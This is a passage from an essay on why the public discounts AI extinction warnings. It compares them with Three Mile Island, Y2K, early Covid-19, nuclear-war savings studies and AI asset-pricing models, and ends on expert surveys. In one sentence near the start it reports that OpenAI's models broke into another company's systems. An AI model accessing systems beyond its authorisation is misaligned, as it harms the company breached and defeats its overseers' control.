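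The benefits of AI are easy to see. Americans surveyed for *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) hoped that AI would write their emails, summarise meetings and make grocery lists. Someone who gives up a chatbot notices the same day, whereas a household could oppose nuclear power without giving up anything it would notice, because electricity from a reactor is no different from electricity from a coal plant. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who had used ChatGPT tended to recognise its benefits, while those who knew more about it saw greater risks. Using AI may therefore make people more favourable towards it and learning about it may make them more wary, though people who already liked the idea were also more likely to try it.

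The survey by Pauer and colleagues included social media, which resembles AI in some ways. Its mostly young participants rated each hazard from 1 to 7.

| Hazard | Perceived risk | Confidence in the authorities regulating it | How often people encounter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 4.6 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Social media | 4.4 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| Commercial aviation | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

People rated social media almost as risky as nuclear power and had much less confidence in social media regulators than in nuclear regulators, but they encountered social media more often than any of the other 32 hazards. Like worried chatbot users, they may keep using it because their own use seems harmless, or because their friends are there.

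The lack of an AI accident is a weaker explanation for public calm than it looks, because Three Mile Island alarmed the public even though it probably killed nobody. Kasperson and colleagues listed events likely to have high signal value, and several had close equivalents in AI in the summer and autumn of 2026. One was an official resigning "in conscience", from which people infer that managers are concealing the risks. Another was pollution spreading beyond a waste site, from which they infer that managers have lost control. The AI equivalent was OpenAI's models breaking into another company's systems. Experts were also arguing in public. Yet opinion on AI hardly moved, which counts against the framework or at least shows that such signals are not enough to change opinion.

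Unlike OpenAI's breach, the Three Mile Island accident happened at a particular place. Families nearby had to decide whether to leave home, and television viewers could see the cooling towers. No one had to consider leaving home because of the breach. Proposed data centres do give AI a physical location, and most residents oppose them.

Because each nuclear plant had a fixed location, opponents could also fight it through local government. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators required plants to have evacuation plans and expected local governments to help prepare them. On Long Island, New York, a utility had nearly finished the Shoreham plant when Suffolk County decided in 1983 that its residents could not evacuate safely and refused to help with the planning. The plant cost about $6 billion and never opened commercially. A company can train an AI model without this kind of cooperation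 from the people it might endanger.

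## The year 2000 computer problem and the first months of Covid-19

Before 1 January 2000, specialists warned that computers might fail all over the world. In early 2020, specialists warned about a new virus spreading from China. Most Americans carried on as normal after the first warning, and they did the same after the second until March 2020. The computers mostly worked, but the virus killed more than a million Americans. Many people seem to have trusted institutions to cope both times, so the two cases help show when institutions deserve that trust.

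### The fault and the warnings

Computer memory was so expensive in the 1950s and 1960s that programmers stored years as two digits. According to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a US Senate committee's first report on the subject, programmers expected owners to replace the machines well before 2000. But many of the programs were still running in the late 1990s. In 1999, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 99 and get 39. In 2000, it would subtract 60 from 0 and get −60. Such errors could stop pensions, bills and bank transfers. Engineers also worried about embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and power stations, because they were hard to find and test.

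The committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, feared that failures would spread from one organisation to another. In June 1998, he said that every organisation in America might fix its own computers and still have major problems (remarks reprinted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*, 1999). He didn't know whether to expect a "bump in the road" or a worldwide recession. Some people built bunkers and stored food and weapons.

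Companies and governments spent several years finding and correcting the dates. The Commerce Department estimated that this cost the United States about $100 billion, roughly 1% of one year's national output, and other estimates were as high as $225 billion.

### More news and less worry

Gallup's *Most Americans Calm And Collected* (1998) reported that 48% of Americans expected the Y2K computer fault to cause major problems. The table tracks answers to this and several other questions through Gallup's August 1999 survey and its last full survey, taken two weeks before the new year.

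| | June 1998 | Dec 1998 | March 1999 | Aug 1999 | Dec 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected major problems | 48% | 34% | 21% | 11% | 7% |
| Expected major problems for themselves | 20% | 14% | 9% | 7% | 3% |
| Very or somewhat concerned | – | 56% | – | 36% | 29% |
| Confident the federal government would be ready | – | 68% | 73% | 81% | – |
| Would withdraw a large amount of cash | – | 31% | 30% | 25% | 21% |
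| Would stockpile food and water | – | 26% | 39% | 36% | 42% |

During the last of those years, the share of people who had heard "a great deal" about the problem rose from 39% to 67%. Worry fell even as people heard more, so heavy news coverage does not always make a danger seem worse.

The trust explanation fits these figures better than it fits the figures on AI. Confidence in large companies and in state and local government rose as worry fell. Good news about the repairs may have caused both changes, but if so, people trusted institutions because of evidence, as they should.

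A July poll by CBS News (1999) seems to contradict this. Just over half of Americans thought the problem would not be fixed in time, yet over half of computer users were doing nothing about it. Perhaps people expected some computers to fail, but not the ones they relied on. In August, 91% were confident in large American companies, 65% in small ones and only 19% in the governments of poorer countries.

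### Trust and the risk perception paradox

One reason for the risk perception paradox that Wachinger and colleagues described is that people trust others to deal with the danger. A family that trusts the engineers who built a flood wall has little reason to move its furniture upstairs, and will lose more if the wall fails.

The Y2K polls fit the paradox only partly. About half of Americans planned no precautions, and fewer people planned to withdraw cash as confidence grew. But the share who planned to stockpile food and water rose, even though fewer people expected shops to run short. Some officials had advised households to stock up as they would for a bad storm, so people who trusted the government may have stocked up on its advice. Buying tinned food also risked little money, since a family could eat it later.

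Officials wanted people to prepare a little but not too much. If everyone had withdrawn their savings, the banks would have run out of cash even if their computers had worked perfectly, a worry the Los Angeles Times reported in May 1999. Officials therefore had a reason to reassure the public whether or not the banks were ready, which made their reassurances weaker evidence of readiness.

But the public had evidence as well as reassurance. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), describes how telephone companies assessed the power industry, banks assessed the telephone companies, and the power industry assessed both. They published what they found, and each stood to lose money if another failed. A congressional subcommittee graded federal agencies every quarter, and the financial regulator took action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness. These checks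 provided much better evidence than anything AI companies offered in 2026, when outside assessors worked at OpenAI by invitation.

### What failed on the day

Hundreds of faults occurred, almost all of them minor. About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down, and some credit card customers paid twice. Payments of $50 million from Medicare, the public health insurance programme, arrived a day late. Seven American nuclear plants had small faults in systems unrelated to safety. The most serious American failure may have been at a ground station that handled data from spy satellites. Dialysis machines failed in Egypt. In a CBS News poll on 2 January 2000, only 1% of Americans said they had had any problem themselves.

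### Whether the repairs prevented a disaster

Sceptics pointed to countries such as Italy, Spain and Russia, which had spent less per person than the United States but also had few serious failures. If unrepaired computers were so dangerous, they argued, those countries should have suffered.

The Senate committee admitted it was surprised that other countries had reported so few failures, and gave several reasons. Those countries depended less on computers. They had started repairs late, but could use American tools and experience to work quickly. Multinational companies had fixed the systems in their own foreign offices. Some organisations set their clocks back or worked by hand for a few days. Governments also had little reason to admit to failures. Thirty-two countries officially reported none, though reliable news services had found many in some of them.

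These reasons are plausible, but the committee thought of them after its predictions had failed. It had also spent almost two years urging people to do the work, so it was not a neutral judge of whether the work was necessary.

Organisations that skipped a repair provide better evidence. Shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their card payment software charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland could not open its accounts because it had not updated the program. Lifts and air conditioning failed in government buildings in Kazakhstan that lacked the manufacturer's upgrade. The committee had not confirmed every report, but these cases suggest that the fault was real and that the repairs worked. They also suggest that most unrepaired computers would have caused only a nuisance, although thousands of such failures on the same morning might have done more serious harm.

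In late 1998 experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail, but tests a year later found a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The most frightening predictions, such as widespread power cuts, had depended heavily on those chips failing.

So the danger was real but overstated, and it is less clear whether it justified spending $100 billion on repairs. A recession that cut American output by 3% for a year would have cost nearly $300 billion. If preventing such a recession had been the only benefit, the repairs would have needed to lower its probability by about 33 percentage points to be worth the money. That is a large reduction, but the repairs also prevented many smaller losses, and some of the money went to new computers that companies would soon have bought anyway.

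### Why successful prevention looks like a false alarm

Suppose someone in 1999 thought there was a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would cause a disaster, and a 90% chance that the repairs would prevent it. A quiet New Year's Day was certain if the danger was imaginary and 90% likely if it was real. After the quiet day, that person should still have thought there was a 47% chance (0.9 / 1.9) that the danger had been real. Better repairs would have made the quiet day even less informative.

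At first, most people credited the repairs for how few problems there were. In the CBS News poll, 63% said there were few problems because of the time and effort spent fixing them, while 32% said the problems were never serious. When YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over in January 2024, only 14% called Y2K a serious problem that had been effectively managed, while 68% called it "an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources". The change may be smaller than it looks, because YouGov's question had no option for people who thought the danger was exaggerated but the repairs were sensible, and some respondents were only five years old in 1999.

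People also remember others being more worried than they were themselves. In 2024, 32% said they had been concerned about Y2K at the time, while 72% remembered most other people being concerned. In December 1998, 56% had told Gallup they were concerned. Only 7% remembered their family stockpiling supplies, but about a quarter of the public told CBS News just after the event that they had stored food or water.

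If people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the public may remember a scare that came to nothing and take the next warning less seriously. The gym trainers who told Oliver that there is always a scare may have been counting some dangers that other people had worked to prevent.

### Official reassurance in early 2020

Trust also seemed reasonable at the start of 2020. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index, an independent assessment, had ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries for their ability to handle an epidemic. A 2016 British government exercise, Cygnus, had found that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, but the government did not publish that finding until October 2020.

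On 22 January President Trump said of the virus, "We have it totally under control." Through much of February, federal health officials described the immediate risk to most Americans as low. On 25 February one of them, Nancy Messonnier, warned that disruption to everyday life might be severe. The next day Trump called the risk "very low", leaving the public to choose between conflicting assessments from the same government.

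Heather Hallett, the former judge who chaired Britain's public inquiry into its response to Covid-19, called February 2020 "a lost month" in *Module 2 Report* (2025). The country's four governments knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus, with great loss of life, yet they did not speed up their response. The Doctor, a magazine for British doctors, noted that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair the government's emergency committee until 2 March.

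Ministers were calm partly because they trusted their own officials. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* blames misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that Britain was well prepared. Limited testing also hid how far the virus had spread. Citizens who relied on ministers were therefore relying on the department too, so the extra layer of government gave them little added protection.

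The government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home a week later. The inquiry cites modelling which found that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July, or 48% of the total. The exact number depends on the modellers' assumptions about behaviour, but a week could easily matter that much. *Know your epidemic, know your response* (Ciancio, Kämpfen and colleagues, 2020) reports that infections in the United States were more than doubling every three days in mid-March, a rate at which they would grow fivefold in a week.

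### Normalcy bias

Some writers blame the delay on normalcy bias, the tendency to underestimate the chance of a disaster and expect life to continue as usual. Resilience's *Normalcy Bias* (2026) applies the term to Johnson, who said in early March that he had shaken hands with everybody at a hospital, but it gives no evidence that the bias caused his behaviour. The term can describe calm without explaining it, and the inquiry found other causes, such as bad information. Still, the governments knew the worst case and did little, so bad information can't be the whole explanation.

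A 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley provides firmer evidence of something similar. They had students fill in questionnaires while smoke poured into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Those who sat with the actors noticed the smoke but seem to have taken the actors' calm as a sign that it was harmless.

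Each person who carries on as normal gives everyone else a reason to do the same, even if none of them knows anything about the danger. This may have happened in February 2020, when shops and offices were full, and it may be happening with AI.

### What people believed about their own risk

*Changes in risk perception and self-reported protective behaviour during the first week* (Wise, Zbozinek and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,591 Americans between 11 March, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and 16 March. It surveyed 375 of them twice, about five days apart.

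On average, participants put their own risk of infection at 43 on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated the average person in their neighbourhood, state and country as more likely to catch the virus than they were. Psychologists call this optimism bias, the belief that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to others. Any one person may be right to think so, but not everyone can be safer than average.

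Half of these participants were 30 or younger and most were students, which may have given them some reason for optimism. But youth was probably not the main reason they were optimistic, because age explained only 0.5% of the differences in optimism.

Participants who thought they were likely to catch the virus washed their hands and stayed at home more. How ill they expected to become made no clear difference. People in the urn experiments on insurance also paid more attention to the chance of a loss than to its size. If this is how people generally respond to danger, they will be slow to act on any unlikely disaster.

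Optimism kept most people calm only briefly. Within five days, the participants who answered twice saw more risk to themselves, stayed at home more and became much less willing to attend gatherings. The gap they saw between their own risk and other people's also narrowed slightly. *Who Takes Precautionary Action in the Face of the New H1N1 Influenza?* found a similar change in the 2009 flu pandemic, when people came to see their own risk as nearly equal to their peers'.

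About 8% of participants did much less than the rest to protect themselves. They were no younger or less educated, but felt that the pandemic had not affected them and rarely looked for news about it. More warnings in the news might therefore have missed the people who most needed them.

### Whether fear or the law kept people at home

Participants could have exaggerated their caution, but mobile phone records show that people did stay away from shops. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used data from about 45 million phones to count visits to 2.25 million American businesses. Visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and the middle of April.

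Governments were ordering people to stay at home at about the same time, but the orders accounted for only about 7 of the 60 percentage points by which visits fell. Goolsbee and Syverson estimated this by comparing businesses in the same local area but under different rules. For example, Moline and Rock Island, in Illinois, were under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the river in Iowa, were not. Visits collapsed on both sides of such borders.

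Other details suggest that fear of infection kept people away. Visits began to fall before most of the orders, fell further where more people had died, and fell most at the busiest shops. When governments lifted their orders, visits recovered by only about 5%.

However, the comparison probably understates the effect of government orders. People in Davenport could hear about the order in Illinois and conclude that the virus was serious. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* makes a similar point about lockdowns as signals. If an order frightened people equally on both sides of the border, Goolsbee and Syverson's method would count none of that fear as an effect of the order. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, found a larger role for the law. They studied economic growth in 42 countries, and in some of their calculations lockdown strictness mattered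 more than the death rate.

Even if stay-at-home orders had several times the effect that Goolsbee and Syverson found, much of the change in behaviour would still have been voluntary. People who had carried on as normal in February reorganised their lives within weeks, so their earlier calm cannot have come from a fixed inability to take danger seriously.

But anyone who waited for visible deaths before reacting was late. People who die of Covid-19 typically die about three weeks after infection. If infections double every three days, they double seven times in three weeks, so by the time the first death appears in the news, there are 128 times as many new infections per day as when that person caught the virus.

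### When trust led people to act

In late March trust seems to have made people more careful. Olivier Bargain and Ulugbek Aminjonov compared European regions in *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19* (2020) and found that once governments brought in restrictions, people in regions with more trust in politicians cut non-essential trips more than people elsewhere. High-trust regions may differ in other ways, such as how many people can work from home, so trust may not explain the whole difference.

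Britain's Covid-19 inquiry judged that the "Stay at Home" campaign was effective at getting people to comply with the first lockdown. It also found that later reports of ministers and advisers breaking the rules damaged public confidence.

These findings are compatible with the risk perception paradox, because trust makes people more likely to follow official advice, whatever it is. People who trusted their government had reason to relax in February, when it told them the risk was low, and to stay at home in late March. Their safety therefore depended on the government's advice, which in Britain came too late.

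We cannot tell from the change in March whether people needed to see the danger or to have something useful to do about it, because both came within days of each other. The danger was also obvious during the Cuban missile crisis, but families could do little about it and few changed what they did. In March 2020 anyone could wash their hands and avoid crowds, which protected others as well as themselves. This contrast suggests that a visible danger is not enough to end public calm, and that people also need something to do that seems likely to work, but nobody has yet offered chatbot users who worry about AI a precaution as simple as handwashing.

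## Savings, interest rates and share prices

People can tell a pollster that humanity may not survive the decade without acting on it, but paying into a pension makes sense only for people who expect to live to spend it. Savings can also help distinguish between explanations that protests can't tell apart. People who expect a catastrophe but feel powerless to prevent it should save less, because they can still spend their money before it comes, while people who neglect the danger or don't believe in it should save as usual. Olson's collective action problem doesn't arise either, because saving less doesn't require anyone else to join in.

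### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

In 1986 the economist Joel Slemrod used American data to test whether people save less when the threat of nuclear war seems greater. He compared private saving with the amount of press coverage of nuclear war and with the Doomsday Clock, on which the editors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists show how close they think the world is to such a war. On both measures, Americans saved much less when the threat was greater, but he did not consider his tests conclusive.

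The Doomsday Clock is a poor measure of public fear. In 1960 the editors who set it moved the hands away from midnight, while a growing share of Americans expected a world war. They also moved the hands only 11 times between 1947 and 1984, so a few recessions or tax changes at the right moments could produce the same pattern.

Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared 19 mostly rich countries between 1981 and 1984. A 10% increase in the share of people who thought a world war likely was associated with a private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower, after he allowed for other influences on saving. That seems too large to be the effect of fear alone. Even if 10% means ten people in a hundred, those ten would have had to cut their saving by an average of 41% of their income to lower the national rate that much. Fear may also have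 affected people who thought war unlikely, but the countries probably differed in other ways whose effects can't be separated from those of fear with only 19 data points.

The best of these studies, Bruce Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, compares individuals using telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be running down their savings, even after allowing for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. But people struggling to save may be gloomier about everything, and those who still feared nuclear war in 1990, when most Americans had stopped expecting it, may have been unusual.

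The results of all three studies agree, which is some evidence that Americans who seemed calm about nuclear war were acting on their fear in a way nobody could see. This fits the idea that they felt powerless better than the idea that they neglected the risk.

### Why fear of extinction should raise interest rates

If enough people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract savings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) applied this reasoning to AI in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. People who expect AI either to kill them soon or to make them rich have little reason to save, so either belief, if widespread, should raise the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation).

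Their argument starts from a standard formula called the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction as a separate term, it is

r = ρ + h + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, and ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. The term h is the annual hazard of extinction, which Chow and colleagues include in ρ. The term g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

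With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is an annual hazard of about 1.05% (1 − 0.9^(1/10)), which raises the rate to about 4%. The rate rises because a lender with a 10% chance of not surviving to collect must be owed $111 instead of $100 to break even on average, and an extra 11% over ten years is about 1% a year.

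Fast growth would also raise the real interest rate. If everyone knew that AI was about to raise growth from 2% to 30% a year, the formula would give a rate of 31%.

Nobody knows that, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also modelled uncertainty in the forum post where they first made the argument. They assumed that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, had a 15% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise growth to 30% a year.

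| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real interest rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% within about 20 years | 0.5 |
| 20% within about 20 years | 1.1 |
| 45% within about 20 years | 3 |
| 50% within ten years | 6.5 |
| 50% within five years | 13 |

The actual 30-year rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and real rates in their data had never gone above 5%. They concluded that investors saw very little chance of transformative AI within ten years.

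In their model, the prospect of extinction from AI raises interest rates about as much as the prospect of rapid growth, because people who expect to die soon and people who expect to become enormously rich both have little reason to save. The interest rate would be 2.8% without transformative AI, 5.8% if such AI were certain to be safe, and 6.3% if it were certain to kill everyone. Interest rates can therefore suggest how likely investors think transformative AI is, but not whether they expect it to be deadly.

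Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% can imply very different interest rates, depending on how deadly one expects AI to be. Someone who accepts the estimate and thinks transformative AI has a 15% chance of being deadly must think such AI has about a two in three chance of arriving within the decade. If investors believed that, interest rates should be more than six percentage points higher. But someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can reach 10% while giving it only slightly more than a 10% chance of arriving. If investors believed that, rates would be only about one point higher. Low interest rates are therefore stronger evidence against the view that superintelligence will arrive soon and go well than against the pessimists' view.

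The theory behind the growth half of the argument is also less certain. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings entirely new goods, people may want to save for them however rich they expect to be. Chow and colleagues acknowledged such exceptions, but found that a higher risk of death raises interest rates in all standard types of model.

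Expecting a disaster leads people to save less, and so raises interest rates, only if they don't expect to survive it. Those who expect to survive may save more to prepare, which lowers interest rates. People who feared nuclear war may have saved less because most Americans in the 1980s did not expect to survive it.

There is better evidence that people plan differently when their expected lifespan changes. In Malawi, according to research that Chow and colleagues cite, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But they had a test result, whereas someone who hears a warning about AI has to decide whether to believe it.

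### Where interest rates stand

Real interest rates have risen since Chow and colleagues first wrote. In a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms (*Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*). According to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026), the ten-year rate rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.95% by early December 2026.

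That rise of 1.35 points has more ordinary explanations than investors coming to agree with Hubinger, although it is slightly more than his figure should add. Halperin attributed the rise since the pandemic mostly to central banks fighting inflation, and thought that technology companies' borrowing to build data centres had probably contributed. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) showed that the increase in ten-year yields since late February was mostly in real rates, but most of that period came before the September warnings. When yields rose on 9 November, Morningstar's *U.S., Eurozone Bond Yields Rise Ahead of Inflation, Rates Outlook* (2026) pointed to inflation and the expectation that central banks would raise rates.

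Such moves can easily hide the effect of a 10% chance of extinction. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reported that the ten-year real rate rose from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days that month. That rise is more than a quarter of what Hubinger's figure should add to the rate for the whole decade.

The model is not precise enough either. With no chance of transformative AI, it predicted a 30-year rate of 2.8% at the end of 2022, when the actual rate was 1.6%. That error of 1.2 points is larger than the effect we are looking for. Chow and colleagues reply that growth of 30% a year would outweigh everything else that moves interest rates. That is a good answer about an AI boom, but it doesn't help us detect a one-point effect.

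### Bond yields around AI releases

Researchers can also study how interest rates change after news about AI, rather than the level of rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi examined American government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Yields, the annual returns that buyers earn at the current price, fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks.

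Chow and colleagues' argument implies a rise. To check whether the fall was a coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the measurement 5,000 times, using random dates from the same years. Over 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance would produce such a result about 4% of the time, even allowing for the number of bonds they tested. Over 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance.

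The pattern was clearer when Andrews and Farboodi separated the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only when the date moved earlier. The first version of the study covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and the fall appeared again in the 2025 data, so it is less likely to be a fluke.

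Investors therefore seem to react to AI progress, but it is hard to say what they fear or hope for. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either the growth investors expected, by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the annual chance they gave to an extreme outcome, by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, that chance would have fallen by 2.9 points, so investors would have had to believe in November 2022 that there was about a one in four chance of an extreme outcome within a decade, and then come to think it less likely as AI improved. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi also looked for other explanations.

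An ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in the risk of extinction should not change the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change for bonds with maturities of nine years or more, although the result was only marginally significant. Changing fears of extinction were therefore probably not the only thing moving yields.

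Inequality is one candidate. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modelled a world where richer households will control more of the AI labour, and found that interest rates rise before the AI arrives. In a second paper by Maresca, described in a Blockworks newsletter, workers who can't buy risky investments save heavily in safe ones, and the interest rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. If two reasonable models by the same economist predict opposite changes in interest rates, we can't infer much about investors' expectations from a fall in yields.

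Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offered another explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. If this were the main reason, the price of insurance against an American government default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found little change in it.

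Daniel Björkegren's follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. This might fit the inequality explanation if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely.

### What share prices can show

Share prices are a worse guide to fear of extinction than bond yields, though they get more attention. Chow and colleagues point out that an AI boom would raise profits, which makes shares more valuable, but would also raise interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. Fear of extinction lowers share prices. A high price could therefore reflect great hope of a boom and great fear of extinction, or moderate hope and no fear.

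During the Cuban missile crisis, companies' shares did worse if their headquarters were in cities that Soviet missiles were more likely to hit, according to one study that Chow and colleagues cite. Researchers can't compare companies this way for extinction, because it would destroy all of them.

The S&P 500 index of large American companies and shares in Nvidia, whose chips several of the labs use, did not move much more around the AI releases than on random dates. Opposing effects may have cancelled out. But it is odd that news important enough to move government bonds hardly affected the leading AI chipmaker's shares, which is a reason to be cautious about the bond result.

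On 19 November 2026, ten weeks after its researcher Hubinger warned that AI might kill people, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Investors paid about $81 billion for 980 million shares, at $83 each, in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

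They could have done so even if they agreed with him. If someone would value a share at $100 without the risk, a 10% chance that nobody survives to own it still leaves it worth about $90 to them. The first day's rise alone was larger than that discount. A worker who expects AI to take their job might even want the shares as insurance, because the shares should do best if AI succeeds. We can infer from the sale that investors expected Anthropic to make large profits if humanity survives, but not how likely they thought survival was.

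### Whether anyone can profit from predicting extinction

Investors who fear human extinction may have no reason to trade on that fear, because they could not collect any profit if everyone died. Chow and colleagues give two replies to this objection.

Investors worried about AI could bet that interest rates will rise, and profit when other people become worried too. Chow and colleagues estimated that investors could make about $1 trillion from American government bonds alone if long-term rates were three percentage points too low. Christiano, the researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, had written publicly that he had bet against 30-year government bonds. The bet fails if AI kills everyone before other investors notice the danger, but Chow and colleagues think this would require an unusually sudden catastrophe.

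Someone who made this bet at the end of 2022 would probably have done well. By March 2026 the rise in the 30-year real rate would have cut the price of a typical fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by roughly a fifth, before counting interest. But if Halperin is right about central banks, the gain had little to do with AI. An investor who is right about AI can also lose money for years if inflation falls. A commenter on the forum post noted that Jane Street, a large trading firm, does not make multi-year bets on interest rates.

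Their other reply does not require anyone else to notice. People who expect to die can borrow now, spend the money and probably never repay it. Chow and colleagues imagine someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 without interest. On average, that person expects to repay only $5.

At Hubinger's 10%, the gain from borrowing is much smaller. A loan of $10,000 for ten years at a real rate of 2.95% costs about $13,370 to repay in today's money. With a 10% chance of never repaying, the expected cost is about $12,030, equivalent to a real rate of 1.9%. But ordinary households pay higher rates than the government, which can easily cancel a saving of one percentage point, and those who survive still have to repay the debt.

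A 10% chance of dying before retirement is a reason to save a little less for a pension, but not to stop. People who accept Hubinger's figure and leave their contributions unchanged are making a small mistake at most, so their behaviour is weak evidence that they are neglecting the risk.

Another commenter argued that most traders have never estimated the chance of transformative AI, and that prices can't contain information that no trader has considered. Others answered that the possible profits give traders a strong incentive to consider it. This answer is persuasive for an AI boom, since anyone who predicts one early can get rich, but much less so for extinction, since traders who predict it correctly won't survive to collect a profit.

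Chow and colleagues also give examples of investors working out what the public did not know. After the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian saw that shares in lithium producers had risen 461%, and correctly concluded that the bombs contained lithium. Some people already knew that secret, whereas no insider knows whether superintelligence will kill everyone.

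Investors have sometimes misjudged rare disasters. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, they underestimated how many American mortgages could default at once. Their record on Covid-19 is more mixed. Share prices began to crash around 20 February 2020, about three weeks before most Americans changed their behaviour and several days before Trump called the risk "very low". But some commenters on the forum post had begun preparing in early February. One of them noted that the crash started just as the virus was clearly spreading in several countries outside China.

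Investors in 2020 were quicker than the public but still waited for visible evidence, and such evidence may come too late if the danger is extinction. Low interest rates are fairly good evidence that investors who have thought about AI do not expect it to transform the economy within a few years. But investors gain so little from a good estimate of extinction risk that they probably share much of the public's neglect of it. Interest rates could be about the same as they are now even if every investor accepted Hubinger's 10% estimate, provided they did not also expect an economic boom.

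## Whether it is reasonable to discount the AI warnings

People who don't believe the AI warnings may have good reasons. Sceptics point out that experts disagree, that earlier predictions of catastrophe were wrong, that the people giving the warnings may profit from them, and that the probabilities are guesses. Most people can't check the technical arguments, so they have to decide whose judgement to rely on.

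In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when experts contradict each other: how well each side argues, how many other experts agree with it, what credentials it has, what interests might bias it, and how often it has been right before. A person can use all five without knowing how a neural network works.

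### How far the experts disagree

In 2023 AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very large figures.

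Skilled forecasters were less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the same year. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, gave 0.38%. The two groups debated for months and hardly changed each other's minds.

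A newer survey seems to show that most AI researchers don't worry about extinction at all. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 of them to name their biggest worry for *What are AI researchers worried about?* Only 3% named existential risk, as *Nature* reported in April 2026. More named malicious use (11%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

The two surveys can both be right, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already spreading. In the survey about worries, no more than 11% of researchers named any single worry, and another 4% named aligning and controlling AI. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own account of the survey, says the answers were valuable as a record of what researchers worry about rather than as predictions.

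The answers also date from the summer of 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2024, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Researchers may have become more worried since, although someone can expect large benefits and still want to slow down.

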